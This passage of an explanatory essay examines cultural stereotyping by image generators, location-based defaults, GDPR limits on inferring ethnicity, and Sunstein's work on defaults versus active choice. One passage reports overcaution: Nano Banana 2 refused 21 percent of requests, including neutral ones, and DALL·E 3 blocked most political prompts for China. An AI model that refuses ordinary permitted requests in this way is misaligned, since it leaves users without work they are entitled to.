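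To check Gemini's ratings, the researchers had people rate pictures of their own countries. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for condition. But the researchers couldn't recruit participants in Nigeria, so the finding about Nigeria relies on Gemini's ratings alone, which may be biased about what poverty looks like there.

A lower average for Nigeria than for Japan could simply be accurate, since Nigeria is much poorer. The stronger complaint is that the pictures leave out most of the range within each country. GeoDiv measures range with a diversity score, in which H is the entropy of the ratings and k is the number of possible ratings:

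diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (k − 1)

The term exp(H) is the effective number of ratings in use. If half the houses were rated 2 and half 3, exp(H) would equal 2, and the diversity would be (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. An even spread over all five levels would score 1. The average diversity for affluence was 0.36, equivalent to using about two and a half of the five levels.

Comparing the generated pictures with real photographs helps separate the models' flaws from those of the scale. In GeoDE, a collection of photographs taken by residents, the objects were more varied than in the generated pictures, scoring 0.60 against 0.44. Their physical condition also varied much more. Affluence didn't, so the low scores for affluence are weak evidence that the models depict an unusually narrow range of it. The comparison is strongest for Nigeria, which supplied more of the photographs than any other country,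 and provides no specific evidence about India or the United States, which supplied none.

Surprisingly, the models depicted Nigeria no more narrowly than the United States. Averaged over GeoDiv's four diversity measures, India scored lowest at 0.34, followed by Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States at 0.36 to 0.37. Nigeria scored 0.39, and Egypt scored highest at 0.41. The models depicted both Nigeria and the United States narrowly, showing dirt roads in Nigeria and tidy lawns in the United States.

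This is consistent with the low flattening score for American prompts in the audit by Urman and colleagues, because a model can draw nearly identical suburban houses without adding an emblem that marks them as American. But it weakens the argument that an American default is safer because models can draw America properly. American users may not notice the narrowness, or may not mind a narrow picture that is also flattering.

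The overall variety score fell from 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest of the four models, to 0.35 for version 3.5 and 0.32 for FLUX.1. None of these is a leading model in late 2026, but newer models still produce stereotypes. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested Google's Nano Banana 2 and found that its rate of stereotyped output rose by 27.5 percentage points when English prompts asked for a comic instead of a photo. For photos, the rate was 17.4 points higher with Korean prompts than with English ones. A default that works for photos requested in English could therefore fail for someone requesting a comic in Korean.

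### Missing the priest and adding the pyramid

A picture can also go wrong by leaving out something local people would expect. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had four models illustrate 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture. One prompt, about a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, didn't mention the priest or sacred fire that someone familiar with such weddings would expect.

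The raters gave images less than full marks for matching the prompt 44 percent of the time. Of those failures, 68 percent involved something the prompt stated and 49 percent something it only implied, with some overlap. Images therefore failed to meet unstated cultural expectations in about 22 percent of all ratings (0.44 × 0.49). Many of the other problems were ordinary failures to follow instructions.

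Raters flagged stereotypes in 10 to 16 percent of pictures, depending on the model, and most often for Asian countries, particularly Japan and Iran. Each model made only one picture per prompt, so the raters couldn't detect stereotypes that become apparent only through repetition, as they would if a model dressed every Japanese family in kimonos.

In Europe and South America, by contrast, raters often struggled to find anything specific to their country in the pictures. A localized default that produced such pictures for a user in Poland would do little harm or good, because the user would get much the same generic scene as before.

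The researchers also had a language model, Gemini, add missing details to the 20 lowest-scoring prompts for each country. It added relevant objects, people and settings, and FLUX.1 generated pictures from the expanded prompts. An automatic measure of how well the pictures matched the original prompts rose from 7.3 to 8.4. Some of that gain could be luck, since prompts that do badly once tend to do better on a second try. The measure's correlation with human ratings was also only 0.30, although the raters' correlation with one another was just 0.38.

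This method revises the prompt, the same step that put pyramids behind an Egyptian jogger. A picture of a Hindu wedding should get the ritual right, but a picture of someone jogging in Cairo doesn't need a monument. A good rewriter would add cultural details when they belong to the activity and leave them out when they only identify the country. For unmarked prompts such as "a living room", it would mostly need to leave them out.

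### Why a country's name attracts clichés

Earlier image generators also stereotyped places. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a region to a prompt made most of the models tested less realistic and less varied, judged against residents' photographs. Cars generated for "Africa" were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert settings. Naming a country usually gave more variety than naming a region, which is a reason to avoid large regions in a localized default.

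One likely cause of stereotyping is how people caption photos. People in Lagos who post a photo of their own living room have little reason to write "Nigeria" under it. They are more likely to name the country when the photo is for outsiders or is meant to show the place. A model would then learn "Nigeria" from photos that people chose to label as Nigerian, which aren't a representative sample of photos taken there.

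The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. *REVISE* (2020), a study of bias in image collections, found that people who photograph under-represented countries are often not locals, judging by the language of their captions. But it found no notable difference in how the country looked between pictures by apparent locals and those by apparent tourists, so the bias may come more from what people label than from who takes the pictures.

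Another cause is that the details that make a country easy to recognize aren't the most common ones there. Suppose 40 percent of office photographs contain a swivel chair, in Egypt and everywhere else. A chair then doesn't help identify the country. If a pyramid is visible in 2 percent of Egyptian photographs and 0.02 percent of others, it is a hundred times more common in the Egyptian ones. A system that selects for pictures that look Egyptian will favour the pyramid, even though 98 percent of Egyptian photographs don't have one.

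Image models contain a mechanism that pushes in this direction. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, explain how a model can turn noise into a picture in small steps, using a technique called guidance:

step = direction of a realistic picture + γ × direction that makes the label easier to recognize

Raising γ makes the picture match the prompt more strongly. If the prompt is "an office in Egypt", the picture may show more signs of Egypt and look less like an ordinary office.

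Automatic scoring can make stereotyping worse. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) measured exaggeration by having a language model list stereotyped elements for each country, then checking how much more strongly generated pictures matched them than real photographs did. Standard measures of how well a picture fits its prompt tended to rise with exaggeration, though human judgements of faithfulness did not. One of these measures gave a higher score to a picture with elephants for "elephant, ant, man", an Indonesian hand game similar to rock-paper-scissors. A developer who used such a measure to filter training data or choose between models would be favouring exaggerated stereotypes.

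This method may understate the exaggeration. The researchers found the real photographs through web searches that named the activity and the country, then kept the five that best matched the prompt according to one of the same measures. Those photographs are probably more clichéd than what a resident sees on an average day.

These causes matter more when the system adds the label. Someone who types "a living room in Nigeria" may well want the picture to look recognizably Nigerian, perhaps for an article about the country, but if the system silently adds "in Nigeria" when someone in Lagos types "a living room", it adds an emphasis the user didn't ask for. The higher resemblance ratings for prompts that named the country don't rule out this problem. Instead of adding the country's name, a company could describe ordinary local features, such as floor tiles and a ceiling fan, or guide the model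 with photographs taken by residents.

### Widening the range within a country

Askari Hemmat and colleagues tried the second approach. Their method stores the pictures it has already made for a prompt and steers each new one away from them. It measures variety with the Vendi score, the effective number of different pictures in a set. Ten identical pictures would score 1, and ten with nothing in common would score 10. Because variety alone can produce nonsense, the method also steers each picture toward two real photographs of the object from the region.

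The researchers tested the method on an older image model, using GeoDE's photographs for comparison. Recall, which measures how much of the real photographs' variety the generated pictures cover, rose from 0.34 to 0.49. Precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, stayed about the same (0.41 and 0.42). Without the two photographs, recall still reached 0.47, but precision fell to 0.35 and the pictures matched their prompts less well. The photographs therefore did more for realism than for variety. A company would need to collect them for many objects and places and choose them carefully, since two photographs of rich homes would make every generated room look richer.

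GeoDiv used a simpler method for India. It specified different levels of affluence in the prompts and generated more images at the levels that had been rare. Indian raters then judged the original and balanced sets.

| Model | Affluence diversity, original | Affluence diversity, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

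The average gain of 0.33 shows that the models could draw a wider range of Indian scenes when prompted to. This matters for localization because the rewriter could add that instruction to prompts. But a perfect score requires equal numbers of pictures at all five levels, and fewer than a fifth of Indian homes are luxurious. A company would have to choose between matching the country's real distribution, which would leave most pictures modest, and showing the extremes more often than they occur.

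Making pictures more accurate doesn't necessarily make them more varied. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) describes adjusting particular neurons in an image model so that its pictures better fit the culture associated with the prompt's language. Ratings of cultural fidelity improved, but visual variety hardly changed. More training data may not increase variety much either. In the study of captions by Basu and colleagues, countries with more pictures in the data had only somewhat more varied pictures.

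### What would count as solving it

A convincing test would use the whole system as people use it, with the revision step and the localized default switched on. Researchers would type "a lawyer" from Finland, make a few hundred pictures and compare them with photographs of lawyers taken by residents throughout the year. The aim would be for snow to appear as often in the pictures as in the photographs, rather than to remove it. If snow appeared in 10 percent of the photographs and 60 percent of the pictures, the system would be exaggerating. A system with a true rate of 10 percent would usually show snow in 6 to 14 percent of a batch of 200 pictures.

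The same comparison should cover roofs, furniture, roads and clothes, and the generated images should vary about as much as the real ones. On GeoDiv's scale, that would mean closing the gap between 0.44 and 0.60 for the objects themselves. A generator could still score well for a whole country when its default shows only the capital or the largest ethnic group. For this reason, *Exposing Blindspots* recommends reporting results by province, city and language community.

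Test results can depend on which photographs the generated pictures are compared with. Hall and colleagues found that adding "Africa" to prompts made the results worse when they used GeoDE for comparison, but better when they used Dollar Street, a collection that deliberately includes many poor and remote homes. The generated pictures resembled some parts of African life more than others, so a fair test needs photographs from a representative sample of households.

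A refusal should count as a failure too. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21 percent of requests, including neutral ones such as a prompt about Persian people's social and cultural outlook. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused only 0.3 percent. In the audit by Urman and colleagues, DALL·E 3 blocked 72 percent of political prompts for mainland China but under 17 percent for English-speaking countries. If a localized default added "in China" to "a politician" without telling the user, the user might get no picture and not know why.

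Residents would also need to judge the pictures, but they don't all object to the same things. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss participants recognized stereotypes in pictures of Switzerland but didn't much mind them, because they matched the idealized image that the country uses to attract tourists. Ugandan participants worried that stereotyped pictures would put tourists off. If researchers asked residents only whether they liked a picture, flattering stereotypes would pass, such as a view of the Alps from every office window in Zurich. Researchers should therefore ask residents separately whether each batch looks like ordinary life where they live and whether they would be content for a stranger to see it.

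## Whether location is a fair guide to a user's culture

Even if an image generator could draw every country well enough to satisfy the people who live there, a localized default could still give users the wrong picture. Inferring the right one from a user's location works only if the product detects that location correctly, the user identifies with the majority culture there, and the picture is for a local audience.

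Say the product gets the location right 98 percent of the time, 80 percent of correctly located users identify with the majority culture, and 70 percent of the pictures those users make are for local people. Multiplying the three gives the chance that the whole inference holds:

P = 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.55

In this invented example, the share of pictures with a local audience matters most. Raising it from 70 to 90 percent would bring the result to 0.71, while perfect location data would bring it only to 0.56. A company would therefore gain least from locating users more precisely.

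Some of the other 45 percent of pictures would still be acceptable. A Polish engineer working in Lagos may well want a Nigerian house, and plenty of users don't mind what they get. Even 55 percent is far above the 17.8 percent limit for a global default, and that limit would also fall if we accounted for identity and audience.

### Where most residents are foreign

Location is a much worse guide to a user's culture in the United Arab Emirates. GLMM's *UAE- A methodology for estimating the Emirati and non-Emirati populations (2010-2022)*, from a research programme on migration in the Gulf, estimates that 8.96 million of the country's 10.29 million residents in 2022, or 87 percent, were not citizens.

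The government publishes the total population but no breakdown by nationality. GLMM therefore started from an official estimate of the number of citizens in 2010, added citizens' births, subtracted their deaths, and counted everyone else as foreign. It warns that nobody can check how accurate the result is. The Migration Policy Institute's *United Arab Emirates* gives a lower United Nations figure for the immigrant share of the population, 74 percent in 2024.

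If only citizens identify with Emirati culture, the second number in the calculation falls from 0.8 to 0.13, and the result falls to about 9 percent. With the United Nations figure, the result would be 18 percent. Some foreigners who grew up in Dubai surely feel at home in Emirati culture, so both results may be a little low.

A company could match the people in its pictures to everyone who lives in the country, as Adobe's demographic mix is meant to do. But it would need a breakdown by nationality, which the government doesn't publish. Even with good numbers, the mix would suit a picture of a crowd in a shopping centre but not one of a wedding, because a user from Kerala would usually get a wedding from another community.

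Location is a much better guide to some subjects than to others. Everyone in Dubai sees the same towers and road signs and uses the same banknotes, but they don't all marry, cook or pray in the same way. A localized default for "a street" therefore works if the user's location is correct and the picture is for local people. A default for "a wedding" also requires the location to indicate the user's culture.

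### Comparing the signals

An IP address usually identifies the right country. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026), which covers a December 2025 meeting of internet engineers, estimates country-level accuracy at more than 95 percent. *IP geolocation accuracy*, by MaxMind, a company that sells geolocation data, puts it above 99 percent, especially if VPN users are left out.

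Leaving out VPN users may make the accuracy figure too high. In *Where are you?*, an account of the same workshop, Huston (2025) reports that about 1.75 billion people, a third of all internet users, regularly use VPNs. Many of them probably connect through their own country or use the VPN only for certain sites. But if a tenth of a generator's requests came through a VPN in another country, 99 percent accuracy would fall to 89 percent, and the 55 percent in the first example would fall to 50.

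Satellite connections and address transfers can also cause location errors. Huston says many French customers of the satellite service Starlink connect to the internet through Germany, Italy or the United Kingdom. Iyengar and colleagues mention that when an Asian provider transfers a block of addresses to a European one, some databases continue to place users of those addresses in Asia for weeks or months.

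A company can use other signals instead, or combine several:

| Signal | What it captures | Who it gets wrong | How the user can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where the connection reaches the public internet | Travellers, VPN users, some satellite customers | Change the connection, unless the product offers a setting |
| Declared profile | The country on the account | People who have moved, or who chose a country for billing | Edit the profile |
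| Interface language | The language the user reads menus in | Speakers of languages that many countries share | Change it, along with all the menus |
| Prompt language | The language of one request | People who write in English out of habit | Write in another language |

A declared profile is probably the best single signal of where someone lives, because it doesn't change when they travel and is visible to them. The advantage of prompt language is that it can vary with the audience. For example, someone in Lagos who usually writes in English but types one prompt in Portuguese may be making an image for Portuguese speakers.

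Language models differ in how they respond to a user's language and country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured how far three models' answers leaned toward collectivist over individualist values. The prompts were in either English or the user's native language, and only some stated the user's country. Stating the country had a large effect in all three models, between 0.55 and 1.21 standard deviations. With the country held constant, switching to the native language moved Claude's answers further toward collectivism and Gemini's toward individualism. The third model responded only to the stated country.

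These were written answers, so the effects may not be the same size for pictures. But a company that passed the language to its prompt rewriter as a hint couldn't assume that the rewriter would use it as intended.

### The people a location gets wrong

Travellers have the easiest problem to fix, because a company can serve most of them by giving the profile priority over the IP address.

An accurate profile can make localized defaults worse for migrants. Someone who moves from Kerala to Dubai and updates their country will start getting images of Emirati weddings when they ask for a wedding. An interface set to Malayalam would be a better clue, but many people from Kerala use their phones in English.

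Location can be a poor guide to culture even for people who have lived in the same place all their lives, such as some members of national minorities. For a Sámi user in Oslo, the IP address and profile correctly indicate Norway, as does the language if the user writes in Norwegian, but it is a mistake to treat "Norway" as a description of that user's culture.

An image generator can give designers with clients abroad an unsuitable image even when every signal is correct, so better location data would not help them.

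A localized default can be right most of the time and still put most of the burden of its errors on people who are already minorities where they live. If the default always shows the majority culture and 20 percent of a country's residents belong to other cultures, the same 20 percent are shown the wrong culture each time. Someone in that group who makes 50 pictures a year of homes, meals and weddings may have to name their culture in all 50. Choosing a culture at random from around the world would produce far more errors, but they would affect nearly everyone.

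### Minorities within a protected group

Political philosophers have discussed a closely related problem. When a state gives a minority group special rights to protect its culture, it may strengthen that group's majority at the expense of smaller groups inside it. Leslie Green discussed these smaller groups in the 1990s as "internal minorities". Quebec's language laws, for example, protect French speakers in a mostly English-speaking country, but English speakers and Indigenous peoples are outnumbered within Quebec.

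Will Kymlicka, another philosopher of minority rights, defends measures that protect a group from the decisions of the larger society, but generally opposes letting the group restrict its own members' freedom. But the same measure can both protect a group and restrict its members.

Country-level defaults can also favour a majority culture over minorities. A Turkish default protects users in Turkey from a system that treats American weddings as normal. But if all its weddings are ethnically Turkish, a Kurdish user in Turkey still has to type "Kurdish" to get a Kurdish wedding. Under the American default, an ethnically Turkish neighbour also had to specify their culture. Localization removes that requirement only for the neighbour, which creates a new inequality between the two users.

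The problem is milder for pictures than for laws, because a default doesn't forbid anything and anyone can override it if the system follows instructions. Localization may also help the Kurdish user, since a kitchen or a street in Turkey probably looks more like their own than one in Ohio does. But they still have to type more to override the default, which implies that ordinary people look like the national majority.

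A company could sample among the cultures in each country so that minority users sometimes see their own. Suppose 80 percent of a country's people belong to the majority culture and 20 percent to a single minority. Always showing the majority culture matches 80 percent of users. Showing each culture in proportion to its numbers matches 68 percent on average, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The majority's chance of a match falls from 100 to 80 percent, and the minority's rises from zero to 20 percent. Whether that justifies a 12-point drop in overall matches depends on how important the company thinks it is to avoid a default that never shows some users their own culture.

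Many minorities are concentrated in one part of a country, so regional defaults could fit them better than national ones. But a company that relied on IP addresses would often pick the wrong province. MaxMind puts the typical accuracy of IP geolocation at 55 to 80 percent for a state or province and 20 to 75 percent for a city. Members of a minority who had moved to the capital would also still get the majority's default.

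The remaining option is to guess each user's background from their name, their earlier messages or the way they write. This would serve minorities best, but it is also the most intrusive.

### What a conversation gives away

Language models can often infer a user's country from one or two clues. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote nearly 5,000 artificial conversations for users from ten countries. Some contained no clue to the user's country, and others contained one or two, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac or a phone number in the French format. The best model in each family named the right country about 80 percent of the time with one clue, and the models were almost always right with two.

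The researchers then tested whether the models used this knowledge. A model saw a picture and had to answer a question about it in units that suited the user, such as 104°F for an American or 40°C for someone in France. The models did much worse at this than at naming the country. When the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering, most of the gap closed in the larger models.

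So a model may infer that a user is French without changing its answer. A company therefore can't tell from an image generator's ordinary output how much the system has inferred about a user, and one added instruction could make an unused inference the basis for its default images.

The 80 percent figure is probably higher than it would be in real conversations, because the researchers chose clues that pointed clearly to one country. They also treated country as a stand-in for culture. A Senegalese student in Lyon who shops at Fnac would count as French, and a model that answered "France" would be marked correct. The study can show that models are good at inferring location, but it provides little evidence about whether they can infer a user's identity.

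Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because they are relatively safe to adapt. A country normally has one official set, and getting an answer in Celsius has little effect on how people see themselves. Even so, they had to leave Britain out of the questions about distance and room size because people there mix metric and imperial units.

Only some requests should be answered differently depending on who is asking. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), a reviewer labelled which medical prompts should get answers that vary with the user's identity. Image generators could use a similar list, which would include "my grandmother's kitchen" but not "a diagram of a kitchen sink".

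*I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) gives a well-documented example of an unwanted guess. The software developer Simon Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog, Cleo, and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. The costume was good, but the picture also had a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where Willison lives.

When Willison asked about the sign, ChatGPT answered that it matched the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. A model's explanation of its own output isn't reliable evidence, but OpenAI had recently let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. When Willison got it to print its stored summary, the summary listed Half Moon Bay as his home. It also listed his location as the United States, with a note that this might be wrong if he was using a VPN.

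ChatGPT had Willison's location right, but the picture was still not what he wanted. ChatGPT removed the sign when he asked, and he objected less to the sign than to losing control over what information the model used. A Californian house in the background would have been harder to notice than the sign.

At the time, users could switch the feature off or archive individual chats to keep them out of the summary. In August 2025 OpenAI added memory limited to a single project, which Willison had asked for. This kind of memory would also suit a designer who doesn't want one client's country to influence the pictures made for another.

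### Whether an accurate guess is acceptable

A system can use location without guessing anyone's ethnicity. When a request comes from Turkey, the system can assume that the picture should show people who live there, without assuming that the user is Turkish. Assuming the user is Turkish could produce the same picture, but a company that stores that assumption has created a record about someone's origins.

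Even a correct record of a user's culture can do harm. If someone types "a family dinner" on a shared screen at work, the picture could reveal a background their colleagues didn't know about. In some countries, being identified as a member of a minority is dangerous. A country-level default wouldn't reveal their background, because everyone in the office would get pictures from the same distribution.

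Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or certain other traits, unless an exception such as consent applies. How this affects image generators depends largely on whether data "reveal" a trait when they are only used to guess it.

The EU's Court of Justice has held that data which reveal a sensitive trait indirectly get the same stronger protection as data which reveal it directly. The case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), concerned a Lithuanian law that required an ethics commission to publish officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from it. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reads the ruling as covering racial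 and ethnic origin as well.

Later rulings extended this to commercial data. In a case about Meta, the court applied the protection to records of people's visits to other websites when those visits revealed a sensitive trait, according to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a summary by FRA, the EU's rights agency. In a case about online pharmacies, the court accepted that a degree of probability was enough, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*. Britain's data regulator, the ICO, similarly says in *Special category data* that a company that tries to infer someone's ethnic origin is processing sensitive data, however confident it is in the result.

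The European Commission considered narrowing the rule in 2025. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that a leaked draft would have protected only data that reveal a trait directly, excluding inferences. The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal that November. The chair of the EU's group of data protection authorities was "quite relieved", Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

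None of these rulings concerns an image generator, so applying them to one takes judgement. A default that only adds the user's country to a prompt is probably safe, because living in a country reveals little about ethnic origin. A system that reads old chats, concludes that a user is Gujarati and draws weddings accordingly is much closer to what the court and the regulator describe. Firefly's default, which an Adobe employee explained in terms of ethnicity and the region in a user's profile, falls between the two, though it seems to describe the region's people more than the user.

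A company that wanted to rely on guesses about each user's culture would probably need consent. In the Meta case, the court said that combining data from a company's other services counts as necessary for a contract only if the service's main purpose can't be achieved without it. An image generator can draw a house without using data from the user's email, and Google asks users to opt in before Gemini uses data from their connected apps.

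A visible setting avoids most of these legal questions. A line under the picture could read "Homes in Nigeria (change)". The picture might be the same as with a hidden guess, but the company would have recorded a choice of country rather than a conclusion about the user's ethnicity. With a text box, members of minorities could name their own culture without the company having to infer it.

Visibility can be partial. Willison found Claude's memory easier to accept than ChatGPT's because users could see Claude searching their old chats. These searches show which information the model consulted, but not how it affected the result.

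Settings can fail too. Huston complains that cookie pop-ups make users consent to something they don't understand. Asking "May we use regional signals to improve relevance?" would be no better, but people can answer "Which country should homes look like?"

### Shops, searches and maps

Defenders of localized defaults can reply that much of the internet already works this way. Online shops show prices in the local currency, and maps open on the user's own city. Huston describes how Google's search engine treats "pizza shop" as a request for one nearby. If people accept this, it seems odd to object when an image generator responds to the prompt "a house" with a local one.

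Iyengar and colleagues record the objection that locating people by IP address abuses data never meant for that purpose, since users haven't agreed to it and often don't know about it. Their workshop report lists what participants said and doesn't claim that they all agreed. A position paper that the IAB (2025) published for the workshop proposes replacing IP guesses with a location signal that users control.

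The analogy works well where a user's location determines the answer. Someone in Dubai who searches for pizza needs a restaurant in Dubai whether they are Emirati, Indian or British. The same goes for pictures of a banknote, an electrical socket or a road sign, as long as the audience is local. Mistakes are also easy to notice and fix. A user who sees prices in the wrong currency can usually change the country from a menu, which Firefly's users couldn't do.

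The comparison with maps and currency works less well for weddings, family meals and faces. A shop that shows prices in dirhams assumes only where its customers are. A default that guesses at culture is closer to a clothes shop that shows saris to customers with Indian names and white gowns to those with English ones. Some customers would find that convenient, but many would want to know why they were seeing different clothes, and the shop would struggle to argue that it was only localizing its display, as maps are localized.

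## Whether setting a default is paternalistic

When someone asks an image generator for "a wedding" without saying where, the picture still has to show some place, and the user hasn't made a choice of country for the company to override. Picking a country may seem paternalistic because the user didn't ask the company to do it, but paternalism means overriding people's choices because you think you know what is good for them. Legal scholars have argued for decades about similar gaps in contracts, where some rule has to settle what happens when people say nothing.

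### Three options and two costs

The Harvard law professor Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, compares three ways to treat people who haven't said what they want. An impersonal default is the same for everyone, like a global default for images. A personalized default depends on what the institution knows about people. Sunstein mentions geography as one of the less ambitious ways to personalize, so a localized default belongs in this group. Inferred personalization is a finer-grained version. Active choosing requires people to decide for themselves, as when a generator asks for a country before drawing.

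Sunstein chooses between the three by comparing decision costs, which are the time and effort people spend choosing, with error costs, which are what they lose by ending up with the wrong thing. A default saves people the effort of deciding but will be wrong for some of them. Active choosing works best when people differ a lot and know what they want, and worst when the subject is technical.

Most users could easily say where the wedding in a picture should take place, and their answers would differ widely. Both facts favour asking them. The main argument against asking is that the question would come up so often, since someone might choose a pension plan once in ten years but make 20 pictures in an afternoon.

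Sunstein is most optimistic about personalized defaults, as long as they are accurate and the institution setting them is trustworthy, because they could suit each person without requiring any effort. He wrote in the 2012 draft that they have "almost all" of the advantages of active choosing, but changed this to "most (not all)" in the published version, *Deciding by Default*.

Choosing can teach people something, while a personalized default tends to give them more of the same. In *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's later book on the subject, Doerfler replies that a personalized default can include variety on purpose. For example, a film service could make two percent of its selections contemporary Scandinavian films. A localized image generator could likewise set one in 20 wedding pictures abroad, though a user who needed a picture for an invitation might consider that a mistake.

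### When a question is worth five seconds

Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose the culture shown matters to the user in half of all prompts. Correcting a wrong picture takes 30 seconds and answering a question takes 5, and the system asks before every picture. If w is how often the default is wrong when culture matters, the average costs per picture are:

default = 0.5 × w × 30 = 15w seconds

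asking = 5 seconds

Asking costs less when 15w is more than 5, which means when the default is wrong more than a third of the time.

| Policy | How often it is wrong when culture matters | Average cost per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling countries by population | 93% | 14 seconds |
| Localized default with many errors | 45% | 6.8 seconds |
| Localized default with few errors | 20% | 3 seconds |
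| Question before every picture | 0% | 5 seconds |

The figure for sampling assumes that these users want their own country, which sampling would pick about 7 percent of the time. The 45 percent is the error rate from the earlier example in which location, identity and audience all had to match.

The threshold of a third depends on how long corrections take. Some Firefly users reported that their overrides failed. If half of all attempts fail, a correction takes two attempts on average, or 60 seconds, and asking becomes worthwhile once the default is wrong more than a sixth of the time. A system that asked only when culture mattered would also lower the threshold to a sixth, because users would answer half as many questions. But a system can't tell from the prompt "a kitchen" whether the user cares which country the kitchen is in.

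Poor pictures of the user's region can change which policy works best. Suppose a model uses the localized default that is wrong 20 percent of the time and takes 3 seconds of the user's time, but draws the user's region badly in a quarter of pictures, adding cowherds or flags that make the user start again. Among users who care about the culture, 20 percent get the wrong region and another 20 percent get the right one drawn badly. Users who don't care would have accepted any ordinary picture, but a quarter of them also get a bad one and have to start again.

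localized default = 30 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 9.75 seconds

asking = 5 + 30 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25) = 8 seconds

Asking also becomes less effective, because some people who answer "Switzerland" will get a picture of a cowherd. But users with no preference can say so and get a picture with no region added. If the model draws everything else well, asking is the better choice once the model spoils more than about 13 percent of its local pictures. So a company could guess accurately what its users want and still do better to ask them.

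A saved setting spreads the time spent on one decision over many pictures. If choosing a region takes 20 seconds and the user makes 100 pictures, the choice takes 0.2 seconds per picture. If the setting is right 90 percent of the time when culture matters, and the model draws the region well, corrections add 1.5 seconds per picture, for a total of 1.7. That is less time than either the question or the better localized default takes, though the user has to make 14 pictures before the setting saves time over that default. For a designer whose clients live in many countries, the setting might be right only half the time. The total would then be 7.7 seconds per picture, and a question before each picture would be better.

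### When asking is paternalistic too

*Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (Sunstein, 2017) argues that asking people to choose is often paternalistic too, because some would rather not. They may be busy, afraid of choosing badly or happy to leave the matter to someone else. Opponents of paternalism usually say that individuals know best what is good for them, or that they have a right to go their own way. Both are also reasons to respect a person's decision to let someone else choose.

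Whether it is paternalistic to ask users to choose depends on the reason for asking. Sunstein applies the charge to institutions that think choosing is good for people, even when those people disagree. A company would be paternalistic in this sense if it believed people ought to think harder about culture and so refused to draw a wedding until the user named a country. But a company might ask only because it doesn't know what the user wants, just as a caterer asks how many guests are coming, and that isn't paternalistic.

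Users should at least be able to skip the question. *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) treats asking people to choose, while letting them decline, as a mild and often attractive form of paternalism, and forcing them to choose as a stronger form. An image generator could offer a button labelled "Anything is fine". The company would still need a default for everyone who pressed it, so asking reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

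Sunstein's *Autonomy by Default* argues that a default intrudes on people's autonomy when it takes away a right or an interest without their explicit consent, and that influencing them is not enough. By that standard, an image generator could intrude on a user's autonomy by searching their email without permission to find out which wedding to show, but not by showing them a Swiss wedding they didn't ask for.

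### Defaults that are meant to be unhelpful

The law has another way to get people to state what they want. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, credits the idea of a penalty default to the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. Under this kind of default, the court fills a gap in a contract with a term that at least one side won't like. That gives the parties a reason to write their own term, and in doing so they reveal information to each other or to the court.

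Sunstein's 2012 essay uses job security as an example. Many employees wrongly believe that the law protects them from being fired without a good reason. If the default did protect them, an employer who wanted to fire people freely would have to ask employees to give up the protection, and the employees would learn what they stood to lose. Boardman notes that scholars still argue over which real rules, if any, count as penalty defaults.

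For "a wedding", an image generator could return two grey figures in an empty room, with the note "Where does the wedding take place?" Users would soon learn to include the country, which takes a few seconds to type. Until then, they would be worse off than if they were asked directly, because they would have to wait for a useless picture before learning what to add. This would also inconvenience people who would have accepted any wedding.

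When the system can ask the user, it should usually do so. A penalty default makes more sense in a developer interface, where the system often can't ask. A developer who saw grey figures in the first test would specify a country before generating a thousand product pictures.

The American-looking default already works a bit like a penalty default, but only for people outside the United States. A real penalty default for images would have to be about equally unhelpful to everyone.

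### How often people keep a default

The cost test assumes that users correct a picture when it shows the wrong culture. Research on other kinds of defaults suggests that many won't. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-in choice, where people had to act to get something, with an opt-out choice, where they had to act to avoid it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was 27 percentage points.

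If that average applied to image generators, and 30 percent of users would switch on local pictures themselves, about 57 percent would have them if the feature were on by default. But the results varied widely. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 datasets, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. They tended to work better for consumer decisions than for environmental ones. They also tended to work better when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

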